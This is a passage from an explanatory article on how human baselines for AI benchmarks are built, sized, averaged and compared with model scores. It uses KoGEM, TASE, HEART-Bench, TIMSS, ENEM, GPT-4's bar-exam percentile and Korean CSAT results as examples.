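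Lin calls the gaps between people and models descriptive because the people answered 20 questions of each type and the models answered 300.

Peng and colleagues matched the items and also allowed for the choice of people. Four psychology undergraduates answered the same 150 questions with the same background material as the models. The researchers then resampled people and items together, a method that works as follows:

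1. Draw 150 items at random from the 150, allowing repeats.
2. Draw four people from the four, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the average human score for the drawn people and items.
4. Subtract the model's score on the drawn items.
5. Repeat many times (10,000 in this case) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The students averaged 80.8%, with an interval of 74.8% to 86.3%. Treating their 600 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 78% to 84%, just over half as wide. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.0% on the same items. The students clearly outscored it, but the size of their 16.8-point lead is uncertain, with an interval of 7.3 to 26.2 points.

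The method has flaws when the panel has only four people. Resampling them captures, on average, three quarters of the variance due to the choice of people, which narrows the interval. But resampling both people and questions counts the random variation in individual answers about three times, which widens it. All four were psychology students recruited through one university's social platform, so no calculation can show how a different kind of person would have done.

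### How large current panels are

Benchmark builders divide their human answers in very different ways. In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread 24 people over 640 questions about sounds and speech, with two to five answers per question. Lin gave all 30 participants the same 60 puzzles. The last two columns of the table give the standard error of the average due to the choice of people and the luck in their answers, assuming half the answers are correct.

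| Benchmark | People | Items per person | Answers per item | Error if *r* = 0.01 | Error if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoGEM (panel) | 352 | up to 20 | over 10 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| SloPragEval | 57 | 50 | at least 6 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| RAIL | 24 | roughly 50 to 130 | 2 to 5 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points |
| StateSight | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| HEART-Bench | 4 | 150 | 4 | 3.2 points | 8.1 points |

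The number of answers per item is a poor guide to how reliable the average is. StateSight has more than twice as many answers per item as KoGEM, but its error is two to three times as large because it has so few participants. Its 60 puzzles are also divided among three tasks, so each human average is based on only 20 puzzles. Lin calculated the confidence intervals for the human averages from the 30 participants' scores, so they account for the choice of people but not of puzzles.

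RAIL has two to five answers per item, too few to measure human accuracy on individual questions well. With two answers, the only possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. The answers are more useful for an overall average, but Jin and colleagues also rank humans seventh against 26 models. The human score alone has an error of 1.5 to 3.4 points, so a different group of 24 people might have ranked a few places higher or lower if several models had similar scores.

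Brglez and Vintar describe GPT-5's accuracy of 81% to 83% on SloPragEval as practically on par with the human average of about 85%. The volunteers' average is known to within a point or so, but the model's score on the 240 test items has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The model could therefore match the volunteers or trail them by several points.

### A test that doesn't justify the sample

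In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to show statistically that their human sample was large enough. TASE has ten tasks, such as counting letters and reordering words, in Chinese, English and Korean. Most tasks have 1,000 items per language. Three native speakers of each language provided the human baseline on 200 randomly selected items per task. All ten published human scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,800, as they would if nine people had each answered 200 items.

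In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They say they compared people's accuracy on the sample with the best models' accuracy on the full set. The p-values were high, meaning chance could easily explain the differences, so they "accept the null hypothesis" that the two accuracies are equal. They conclude that the 200 items accurately represent human performance.

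That conclusion doesn't follow, because people never answered the full set, and comparing them with models can't show how they would have done on it. The described t-test result is also hard to believe. People averaged 89.24% across the tasks, while the best model, o3, averaged 65.60%. On word reordering, the scores were 92.67% and 31.60%. Gaps this large should give tiny p-values.

Zhao and colleagues probably ran a different test. In the main text, they describe comparing "sampled evaluations against full-dataset evaluations", which suggests that they scored the same models on the 200 items and on all of them. This would be a sensible check, but a high p-value wouldn't prove that the sample was good enough. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, writing that a non-significant difference "does not establish equivalence".

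A smaller sample would pass a t-test more easily because the test would miss larger differences. If a model's true accuracy is near 50%, a t-test comparing 200 items with 1,000 others would miss a difference of up to about 8 points. With 20 items, it would miss one of up to 22 points. It would be better to set a tolerable error in advance, perhaps 3 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

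Zhao and colleagues chose the 200 items at random, so the usual standard error formula is enough to estimate how well they represent the full set. At 89% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

The small number of people is a bigger problem, and testing the items can't solve it. With *r* = 0.1 and 200 answers per person, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,800 answers to each task give about as much information as 86 independent ones. On the riddles, where people scored 46.33% and o3 scored 52.17%, the human average would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. Nine people are too few to show whether humans or o3 are better at riddles, but enough to show a human lead of 61 points on reordering.

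### Where to spend the budget

For a comparison between people and a model, the variance of the estimated gap has three main parts:

variance = *A*/people + *B*/items + *C*/answers.

*A* measures how much people differ in ability, *B* how much the gap differs between items, and *C* the remaining random variation in each answer. For the 100-item example above, *B* is about 0.128. If people differ as much as *r* = 0.1 implies, *A* is about 0.025 and *C* about 0.135. The table compares several plans at KoGEM's price of $0.24 per answer.

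| Plan | People | Answers per person | Items | Answers per item | Cost | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 100 | 10 | $240 | 4.4 points |
| Twice the answers from the same people | 50 | 40 | 100 | 20 | $480 | 4.3 points |
| Twice the people | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | $480 | 4.0 points |
| Twice the people and items | 100 | 20 | 200 | 10 | $480 | 3.1 points |
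| Original answers spread over more items | 50 | 20 | 500 | 2 | $240 | 3.0 points |
| The same, with more people | 200 | 5 | 500 | 2 | $240 | 2.3 points |

Collecting twice as many answers from the same people costs another $240 and barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 500 items costs nothing extra and reduces the error by about a third. RAIL's two to five answers per item are therefore reasonable for estimating an overall average, though adding participants would improve the estimate most. Builders who use national exams can often include this many items because decades of old papers are available. If an exam has only 100 usable items, builders can only recruit more people, which can't bring the error below 3.6 points.

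If the builder needs to estimate the difficulty of each item, two answers per item are too few, and it is better to collect about 100 answers on a small set of items than a few on every item. A builder who needs both kinds of estimate can collect many answers on the anchor items and two or three on the rest.

The table ignores the cost of finding each person, checking that they qualify and explaining the task. If these cost *c* dollars per person and each answer costs *a* dollars, the most economical number of answers per person is about

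√((*c*/*a*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*).

At $0.24 per answer and *r* = 0.1, this gives 9 answers per person if each person costs $2 to recruit, and 19 if each costs $10. KoGEM's limit of 20 would thus be close to ideal if each civil servant or student cost about $10 to recruit. With *r* = 0.01, even people who cost $2 to recruit should answer about 29 questions each, provided they don't get tired. A pilot with a few dozen people would give a rough value of *r* before the builder spends the rest of the money.

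## Turning many answers into one human score

The same answers can give quite different human scores, depending on whether the benchmark's builder averages over questions, people or subjects, or instead scores the group's most common answer to each question.

### Four ways to average

Suppose a benchmark has 80 reading items and 20 mathematics items. Forty people answer 20 reading items each and get 80% of them right. Another 200 people answer 10 mathematics items each and get 40% right. Each reading item then has 10 answers, and each mathematics item has 100.

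| Method | Calculation | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | (640 + 800) / 2,800 | 51% |
| Average over items | (80 × 80% + 20 × 40%) / 100 | 72% |
| Average over people | (40 × 80% + 200 × 40%) / 240 | 47% |
| Average over subjects | (80% + 40%) / 2 | 60% |

A model's score is usually the share of items it solves, so the matching human score is the average over items. A model that solved 65 of these 100 items would trail people by 7 points on that measure, but with the pooled score it would seem to lead by 14. Pooling gives mathematics 71% of the weight because more people answered those items.

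Pooling answers distorts the human score most when a benchmark combines published rates with a panel. In KoGEM, the panel covers 39% of the items with about 12 answers each, while the published rates come from at least 10,000 answers per item. If Kim and colleagues had pooled all the answers, the panel would have counted for less than 0.1% of the human score.

The choice of averaging method matters much less when everyone answers the same questions. In *PsycheMME*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked five people to answer each of 300 questions about social situations in videos. They got 1,279 of 1,500 answers right, or 85.27%, and averaging over questions or over people gives the same figure. Averaging the eight question categories equally gives 84.82%. The difference is small because the categories had similar numbers of questions and accuracy varied only from 79% to 92%.

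Questions about people's psychological states make up 32% of the full benchmark's 1,000 questions, but only 12% of the 300 that people answered. Hu and colleagues describe the 300 as a random sample, but a simple random draw would have included about 96 of these questions instead of 36, so they probably sampled each category separately. Weighting the human results by each category's share of the full benchmark gives 85.1%. The paper calculates each model's overall score by averaging over categories, so 84.82% is the right human score to compare it with.

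Exams often give harder items more points, so a human baseline can either weight items by their points or count them equally. In the earlier example of three items worth 2, 3 and 4 points, solved by 90%, 60% and 40% of candidates, candidates earn on average 5.2 of 9 points, or 58%. If the items count equally, the average is 63%. Either figure is acceptable if the model's score uses the same weights.

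### The group's most common answer

A builder can also treat the group as one test-taker and score its most common answer to each question. This majority vote usually scores higher than the average member. Three experts answered 176 questions from HEART-Bench, the benchmark about fictional characters' decisions, without seeing the key. Peng and colleagues report that all three chose the official answer on 157 questions and two did on the other 19. The experts averaged 96.4%, while their majority vote scored 100%.

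The vote helps because it removes mistakes that only a minority makes. If five people each have a 60% chance of solving an item, independently of one another, the chance that at least three succeed is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

With four or five options, the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the rest are spread across the wrong answers. But if one wrong option gets the most votes, the group scores zero on that item, even if many people answered correctly. The table shows two invented ten-item exams taken by a large group.

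| | Items | Choose the right answer | Choose the most popular wrong answer | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam A | 8 | 55% | 20% | right |
| | 2 | 30% | 50% | wrong |
| Exam B | 4 | 90% | 5% | right |
| | 6 | 40% | 50% | wrong |

On Exam A, the average person scores 50% and the vote scores 80%. On Exam B, the average person scores 60% and the vote only 40%.

Models also share mistakes. Hu and colleagues had eight commercial models vote on 72 questions about when to step into a conversation. The vote scored 57.6%, slightly above the models' average of 54.9% but well below the best single model's 66.7%. On 21 of the questions, at least five models chose the same wrong option, and on 18 of those, a minority answered correctly.

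In small groups, the score depends on how the builder treats split votes. Four psychology students answered 150 HEART-Bench questions and averaged 80.8%. At least three of them chose the official answer on 82.0% of the questions, so a vote that required three to agree would score only 1.2 points above the average student. It would score higher if two votes were enough when the other two students chose different wrong options.

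Published response rates don't always show which answer would win the vote. On a four-option item, the right answer must win if more than 50% of candidates chose it, and must lose if fewer than 25% did. Between those values, the result depends on how the other candidates divided their answers. The Japanese reports and the Brazilian records show this split, but a list of error rates doesn't.

A vote score shouldn't be labelled "average human", because it describes a group that corrects its members' mistakes. The closest equivalent for a model is the score of its most common answer to each question over several attempts.

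### Brazilian candidates by family background

The Brazilian ENEM figures given earlier may be vote scores. Locatelli and colleagues present them as the average percentage of correct answers in eight socioeconomic groups, rising from 47% to 77%. But all 40 figures in their table match a whole number of questions once the extra decimals are cut off. For example, the poorest group's 68% in languages is 34 of 50 questions, and its overall 47% is 87 of 184. Averages over thousands of candidates would almost never all match whole numbers of questions. The table probably counts the questions on which each group's most common answer was correct. If so, the average candidate's score could be quite different.

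| | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest group | 68% | 66% | 24% | 27% |
| Richest group | 90% | 88% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 87% | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% |
| MariTalk (trained on Portuguese text) | 82% | 95% | 72% | 29% |

GPT-4 did better than the richest group in humanities and natural sciences but worse than the poorest group in mathematics. The researchers limited each answer to a single token, a short piece of text, so the models couldn't work through a calculation first. That probably explains much of the weakness in mathematics.

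Locatelli and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models answered like candidates from a particular background. For each question, they compared the share of a group that chose each option with the probability a model gave that option. In every subject except mathematics, the models' answers were generally closer to those of richer groups. This could mean that the models reflect richer people's views, or that the models and richer candidates were both often right.

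To separate these explanations, the researchers calculated the average probability that a model gave to each candidate's answers. For GPT-3.5, a candidate's accuracy explained 89% of the variation in this average. Socioeconomic status alone explained 17%, but it explained no additional variation once accuracy was included. The models therefore resembled richer candidates because those candidates gave more correct answers.

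Answering like people is also different from matching their score. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to the candidates' in every subject, even where the other models were more accurate. On average, it gave its preferred option a probability of 75%, compared with 83% for MariTalk and 90% for GPT-4. Candidates disagree with one another, so a less certain model matches their spread of answers better.

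### Pass marks, percentiles and top scorers

Finding a model's percentile requires each person's total score, not just the proportion of people who answered each item correctly. In the four-item example from the first section, the rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% fit many distributions of total scores, including the two below.

| Items solved | Everyone who solves a harder item also solves the easier ones | Success on one item is unrelated to success on the others |
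|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% |

The average is 60% in both cases. If a model solves three items, 30% of the people outscore it in the first case and 9% in the second. The share of people who get all four right could even be zero. Real exams usually fall between the two columns, because candidates who do well on one item tend to do well on others, but not always.

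A builder can also get a percentile from the exam body's published score distribution, but that distribution covers the whole paper. To find a model's percentile on the Korean CSAT, the builder would need to give the model a complete paper, including the easy questions without published rates, and convert its points to the official standardised scale.

Pass marks also apply to complete papers. Suppose two papers each require 60% to pass, and a model scores 90% on one and 40% on the other. Its average of 65% is above the pass mark, but it failed one paper. It is fairer to report how many papers the model passed, as with the Polish professional exams.

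Using the best person in a panel as the baseline has a different problem, because the result depends on the panel's size. Suppose everyone has an 85% chance of solving each of 300 questions. Luck alone would put the best of five people about 2 percentage points above the average, and the best of 100 about 5 points above. The most accurate of the five people in Hu and colleagues' study solved 260 questions and the least accurate solved 253, a gap that luck could easily produce. This is another reason to prefer a high percentile, as Burnell and colleagues do.

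### Item response theory

Even individual totals may not be comparable when people answer different questions. Pupils in TIMSS receive different booklets, for example, so one pupil's 60% may come from harder questions than another's. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together.

Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

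*P* = *e*^(θ − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(θ − *b*)).

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of solving it is 50%. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0, because *e*¹/(1 + *e*¹) = 2.72/3.72. The same person has a 27% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 2.

Suppose two pupils each solve 60% of their items, but the first pupil's items all have a difficulty of −1 and the second's all have a difficulty of 1. A success rate of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so each pupil's estimated ability is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above the difficulty of their items. That puts the first pupil's estimated ability at −0.59 and the second's at 1.41.

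The anchor-item adjustment described earlier follows from this formula, since the odds of a correct answer are *e*^(θ − *b*). If candidates have twice the panel's odds on every item, their ability is higher than the panel's by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and may then rescale these to 500 and 100.

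Large assessments often use a version that allows for guessing and for differences in how well items separate strong from weak pupils:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−1.7*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *c* is the chance that someone with very low ability answers correctly, and *a* controls how steeply the probability rises with ability. The 1.7 is a conventional scaling factor. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success when *c* = 0.25, compared with 50% when *c* = 0.

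### Placing two models among pupils from 56 countries

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, used this approach to compare two models with 13- and 14-year-olds. They chose the 2011 TIMSS mathematics test for the 8th grade, which 56 countries and regions each gave to a random sample of typically about 4,000 pupils. TIMSS has released 88 of the questions, along with the pupils' answers and the estimated difficulty of each question.

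Of the 88 questions, 48 are multiple-choice and 40 are open, and 10 of the open ones allow partial credit. More than a third include pictures, so the researchers tested GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision, early models that could read images. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each model all the questions under 11 slightly different versions of the instructions.
2. They marked the answers by hand, following the official TIMSS rules.
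3. They used the known item difficulties to estimate the model's ability for each version.
4. They averaged the 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

GPT-4V scored above the average pupil in every country, on both percentage correct and estimated ability. Some other rankings changed with the scoring method. Gemini-Pro-Vision moved from 8th to 7th place, Taiwan fell from 3rd to 4th, and Hungary fell from 11th to 16th.

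Margins of error also grew when the researchers used ability instead of percentages. GPT-4V's 95% interval overlapped with that of South Korea, the runner-up, when they used ability, but not when they used percentages. Fang and colleagues read this as a sign that GPT-4V's lead might not be statistically significant, but as in the StateSight comparison, overlapping intervals don't establish whether it is. GPT-4V's interval may also be too narrow, because all 11 estimates come from one model answering the same 88 questions and so provide much less information than 11 independent tests would.

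The researchers could also use individual records to show the spread of pupils' scores within each country, including the 5th and 95th percentiles. This lets readers compare a model with a country's strongest pupils as well as its average pupil, which item rates alone would not allow.

Fang and colleagues argue that percentages wrongly give every question equal weight, because someone who solves two hard questions is more proficient than someone who solves one easy and one hard question. This is true if the two people were given different questions. If both attempted the same three questions, the one-parameter model of item response theory gives them the same ability, because missing the easy question counts against the first person. The theory's main advantage for a human baseline is that it can compare people who answered different questions.

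Few exams publish enough data for this method, which requires a clearly defined population, public questions, and either individual answers or item difficulties. Fang and colleagues knew of only two academic tests that met these conditions, TIMSS and its reading counterpart PIRLS, and only for certain years. Brazil's ENEM appears to meet them too, since it publishes its questions and individual records.

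The method also works poorly for very strong models. If a model solves every question, a higher ability always makes that result more likely, so the usual estimate is infinite. The test can show only that the model's ability is above the range it measures well.

### When models find different questions hard

An ability score assumes that the model is less likely to solve items that people find harder. In *GAOKAO-EVAL*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on China's 2024 university-entrance exam. They used models released before the exam, so the questions could not have been in the training data. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing their source.

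The researchers then compared the models' scores on each question with the one-parameter (Rasch) curve. The curve fit poorly, with an R² of about −0.2. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average score every time, so the curve did worse than simply using the average. The models often scored about as well on hard questions as on easy ones, and their scores varied widely between questions of similar difficulty.

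This is weaker evidence that the models differ from humans than it seems. Lei and colleagues estimated difficulty from human ratings and comparisons that included language models' judgements, rather than from candidates' results, so part of the misfit may come from the difficulty scale. They also compared the models with a theoretical human curve without checking how well real candidates' scores fitted it. The negative R² depends partly on the curve's fixed slope too. If they had fitted the slope as well, the curve could have become a flat line, so it would have fitted the models' scores at least as well as their average does.

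Studies that use real candidates' results have mixed findings. Park and Kim found only a weak link between the error rates of models and Korean candidates, but in KCSAT-ML, models were less accurate on the items that candidates found harder. The fit may therefore depend on the models and the subject. In Lei and colleagues' data, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.10, when they measured difficulty by how much text OpenAI's o1 model generated while reasoning about a question.

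A poor fit makes a model's ability score depend heavily on which questions it receives. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions at every difficulty level, and human ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Difficulty of the test's items | Model's estimated ability | Share of people below it |
|---|---|---|
| All −2 | −1.15 | 13% |
| All 0 | 0.85 | 80% |
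| All 2 | 2.85 | 99.8% |
| Equal numbers of each | 1.34 | 91% |

The same model looks weak on an easy test and exceptional on a hard one. A mixed test gives it a reasonable-looking score of 1.34, higher than 91% of people. A person with that score would solve about 97% of the easy items, 79% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones, but the model solves 70% of each. The score doesn't show that the model fails far more easy questions than a person with the same score would.

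The margin of error doesn't account for this, because its calculation assumes that the formula is correct. Researchers can check that assumption by comparing the model's actual accuracy on easy, medium and hard items with the accuracy its ability score predicts. Fang and colleagues recognise that models and people may solve problems differently, but they report no such check for GPT-4V or Gemini. When predicted and actual accuracy differ as much as in this example, it is better to report the model's accuracy at each difficulty level, next to the human figures for the same items, than a single ability score.

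## How the baseline decides whether a model beats humans

On KoGEM, the Korean grammar benchmark, people scored an average of 63.04%. Kim and colleagues tested 27 models, and only OpenAI's o1-preview did better, with 81.04%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next with 59.97%, followed by GPT-4o with 57.87%. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But Kim and colleagues also published separate scores for each exam. These show how much the choice of exams and people affects whether a model close to the human average beats it.

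### GPT-4o against people, exam by exam

| Exam | Items | Source of human figure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAT, 1st year of high school | 238 | published rates | 72.66% | 63.45% | −9.2 points |
| NUAT, 2nd year | 248 | published rates | 61.58% | 54.84% | −6.7 |
| NUAT, 3rd year | 375 | published rates | 72.45% | 53.87% | −18.6 |
| CSAT | 70 | published rates | 65.88% | 45.71% | −20.2 |
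| HSQE | 178 | crowd panel | 78.60% | 79.21% | +0.6 |
| CSE, local, 9th grade | 108 | crowd panel | 53.80% | 55.56% | +1.8 |
| CSE, local, 7th grade | 100 | crowd panel | 48.07% | 51.00% | +2.9 |
| CSE, national, 9th grade | 104 | crowd panel | 54.91% | 55.77% | +0.9 |
| CSE, national, 7th grade | 103 | crowd panel | 43.42% | 49.51% | +6.1 |

GPT-4o scores below people on all four exams with published rates (the school mock exams and the CSAT) and above them on all five with a crowd panel. Weighted by the number of items, it scores 56.0% against 69.1% for people on the first group and 60.9% against 58.7% on the second. A benchmark made from only one of these groups would have put GPT-4o either 13 points behind people or 2 points ahead.

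The table can't show that the panel was too weak, because the exams differ in other ways too. For example, the exams with published rates have five answer options per question, and the others have four. The earlier correction for guessing removes this difference.

| Corrected for guessing | Exams with published rates | Exams with a panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 48% |
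| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4o's corrected score hardly changes between the two kinds of exam, while the human score drops by 16 points. The number of options therefore doesn't explain the reversal. Claude and o1-preview also did worse on the panel exams, by 9 and 6 points, which suggests that those exams may be harder. That could also explain part of the drop in the human score.

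The exams also differ in content, with more on official norms in the civil-service papers and more on phonology, the sound system of Korean, in the school exams. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o beat people by 4 points on norms and trailed them by 22 on phonology. This difference in content could produce the same pattern even if the panel represented the candidates perfectly. But the human score on norms comes largely from the panel's civil servants, so GPT-4o's lead there may depend partly on whom Kim and colleagues recruited.

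Several of GPT-4o's leads are also tiny. On the HSQE and the national 9th-grade paper, it answered about one more question correctly than the average person would have. Its largest lead, on the national 7th-grade paper, is about six questions out of 103, slightly more than one standard error. Across all five panel exams, its lead is 13 questions out of 593.

The result for GPT-4o therefore changes with the exam and its baseline together, and without anchor items these figures can't separate the two.

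The table shows how large an error in each baseline would have to be to change the result. If real candidates would have scored 2.2 points higher than the panel, GPT-4o would lose its lead on the panel exams. The experiment that paid American pupils for correct answers suggests that low effort alone could cause an error of that size. On the exams with published rates, GPT-4o would match the average candidate only if users of Megastudy's scoring service scored 13 points higher than that average. That is possible, but the users would have to be very unrepresentative.

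Human scores can also vary a lot when the figures come from the same source. Megastudy supplied the rates for both second-year and third-year mock exams. GPT-4o scored about the same on both, as did the 27 models on average, at 36.6%. People scored 61.6% on the second-year papers and 72.5% on the third-year ones, so GPT-4o trailed people by 19 points instead of 7, although its score fell by only 1 point.

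The most likely reason is that different pupils took the two sets of papers. Third-year pupils have had an extra year of lessons and are closer to taking the CSAT. If their recent mock exams copied the CSAT's elective structure, some of the newer rates also come only from pupils who chose the elective that contains grammar. Alternatively, the third-year questions may happen to suit people better than models.

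None of this changes the result for o1-preview, which beat people on every exam. It led by 13 points on the exams with published rates and by 20 on those with a panel, so it would still be ahead even if the baselines were not very accurate.

### Recalculating the human average

The published human average of 63.04% doesn't follow from the human scores in the table. To check it, we need the number of items in each paper, but Kim and colleagues give only the total for each type of exam. We can work out the number for each paper from the models' percentages. For instance, GPT-4o's 63.45% on the first-year mock exams is 151 correct answers out of 238, and the other models' scores also match whole numbers of answers out of 238. These counts add up to the published totals for each type of exam and to 1,524 overall.

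Weighting the models' exam scores by these counts reproduces their published averages. GPT-4o's correct answers add up to 882, and 882/1,524 is 57.87%. The same calculation for people gives 65.05%, two points above the published figure. Weighting all nine papers equally gives 61.3%, and weighting the five areas of grammar equally gives 62.7%, so neither of these averages explains the gap.

Missing response rates could explain it. Megastudy's rates start in 2016, years after KoGEM's oldest exam papers. If Kim and colleagues averaged only the items that had a human rate, the panel's lower scores would count for more. Let *x* be the number of items with a published rate. People averaged 69.11% on the exams with published rates and 58.67% on the 593 panel items, so

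(69.11*x* + 58.67 × 593) / (*x* + 593) = 63.04.

This gives *x* ≈ 427, or 46% of the 931 CSAT and mock-exam items. The mock exams cover 19 years, and 9 of those (47%) are from 2016 to 2024. The close match makes the explanation more plausible, but the calculation assumes that the missing rates are spread evenly over the four exams.

A smaller discrepancy is further evidence of this. Morphology, the study of how words are built, has three subcategories with 87, 29 and 152 items. Averaging GPT-4o's subcategory scores, weighted by the number of items, gives exactly its published morphology score of 51.49%. The same calculation for people gives 56.76%, but the published score is 56.95%. The human scores must therefore weight the items differently from the models' scores, which would happen if some items had no human rate.

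This is still an inference. Kim and colleagues write that they obtained response rates for each question in the CSAT and mock exams, and they don't mention leaving any out. A calculation error is another possible cause. Their dataset is public, and listing the human rate for every item, with its exam and year, would settle the question.

If the explanation is right, KoGEM has human results for about 67% of its questions instead of 100%, and its headline comparison scores GPT-4o and humans on different mixes of questions. The panel exams make up 39% of the questions behind GPT-4o's score but about 58% of those behind the human score. The next table shows how this affects the gap between the two scores.

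| Comparison | People | GPT-4o | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 63.0% | 57.9% | 5.2 points |
| Both weighted by all 1,524 items | 65.1% | 57.9% | 7.2 points |
| Both weighted by the roughly 1,020 items with a human rate | 63.0% | 58.8% | 4.2 points |

The last row assumes that GPT-4o did equally well on older and newer questions within the exams that have published human rates. Scoring it only on the questions with human rates would be better, but would require item-level data.

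People score higher than GPT-4o in all three rows, but the choice of baseline could decide the result for a slightly better model. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five solved examples in its prompt, its score rose from 59.97% to 62.23%, which is 0.8 points below the published human average and 2.8 below the recalculated one. A model that scored 64% would be above the published average but below the recalculated one.

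### One bar-exam score, four groups of candidates

A dispute over GPT-4's score on a US bar exam shows what happens when only the comparison group changes. KoGEM can't show this because its exams and baselines change together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and law professors widely repeated the claim.

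The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the top 10% figure in its report. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the figure came from and whether other groups of candidates would give a different one.

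The claim matches a percentile chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most people take the bar exam in July, and many February candidates failed the previous summer. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. Repeat candidates score much lower on average, so the same score ranks higher in February than in July.

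GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile on Illinois's July chart. Martínez had to estimate the distribution for first-time test takers. He assumed that their scores follow a normal curve, took their average of 287.6 from official data, and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. His percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 35 points.

On that curve, about 62% of first-time candidates score below 298. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed the roughly 31% of first-time candidates who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the remaining 69%, (62 − 31)/69, or 45%, scored below GPT-4. The abstract of his paper gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his tables and this calculation both give the 45th.

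| Comparison group | 298 (GPT-4) | 330 | 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 99th | above 99th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 96th | above 99th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 88th | 99th |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 83rd | 99th |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row of the 298 column. It outscored nine in ten February candidates but fewer than half of the people who passed at their first attempt. Each percentile may be roughly right for its own group. However, a reader would take "test takers" to mean typical candidates, while OpenAI's figure fits a group in which most people had probably failed before.

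The best comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a sensible choice for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, because each person is counted only once. A comparison with new lawyers should include only people who passed. February candidates are hard to justify for either purpose. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion.

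Martínez also questioned the score itself. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners. If they were too generous, every percentile for GPT-4's score of 298 would be too high. Among people who passed, Martínez put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice questions but only the 15th on the essays.

When he repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4's average accuracy was 75.6%, close to the original 75.7%. But it got 70.9% right when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and other guidance. That difference moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this half of the exam, compared with people who passed. Reports that give a percentile should therefore also state the comparison group and the prompt.

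The other columns of the table show that the choice of group matters less as scores rise. At 298 points, the highest and lowest percentiles are 45 apart. At 330 they are 16 apart, and at 370 the score is at or above the 99th percentile in every group. GPT-4 scored in a range where many human candidates score, so changing the group changed its rank a great deal.

### Near-perfect scores

The best models have since moved out of that range on many school-leaving and university-entrance exams. Park and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, when it could reason at length, correctly answered 337 (99.4%) of the 339 Korean mathematics items with human rates in KCSAT-ML. The average candidate's score on these items, calculated earlier from the published difficulty groups, is between 30% and 66%, so the model leads by at least 33 points.

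No realistic correction to the baseline would close such a gap. The candidates who use the scoring service may differ from the rest, and some of their correct answers were guesses, but on more than half of these items, most of the people who tried the item got it wrong. To match Gemini, an average candidate would have to miss only two of the 339 items.

Old exam questions are available online, so they might be in a model's training data. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They typed up the questions within two hours of their release on 13 November 2025 and tested 24 models straight away. Models from the GPT-5 family reached 100 points with some combinations of prompt language and input format. Grok 4, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 97.

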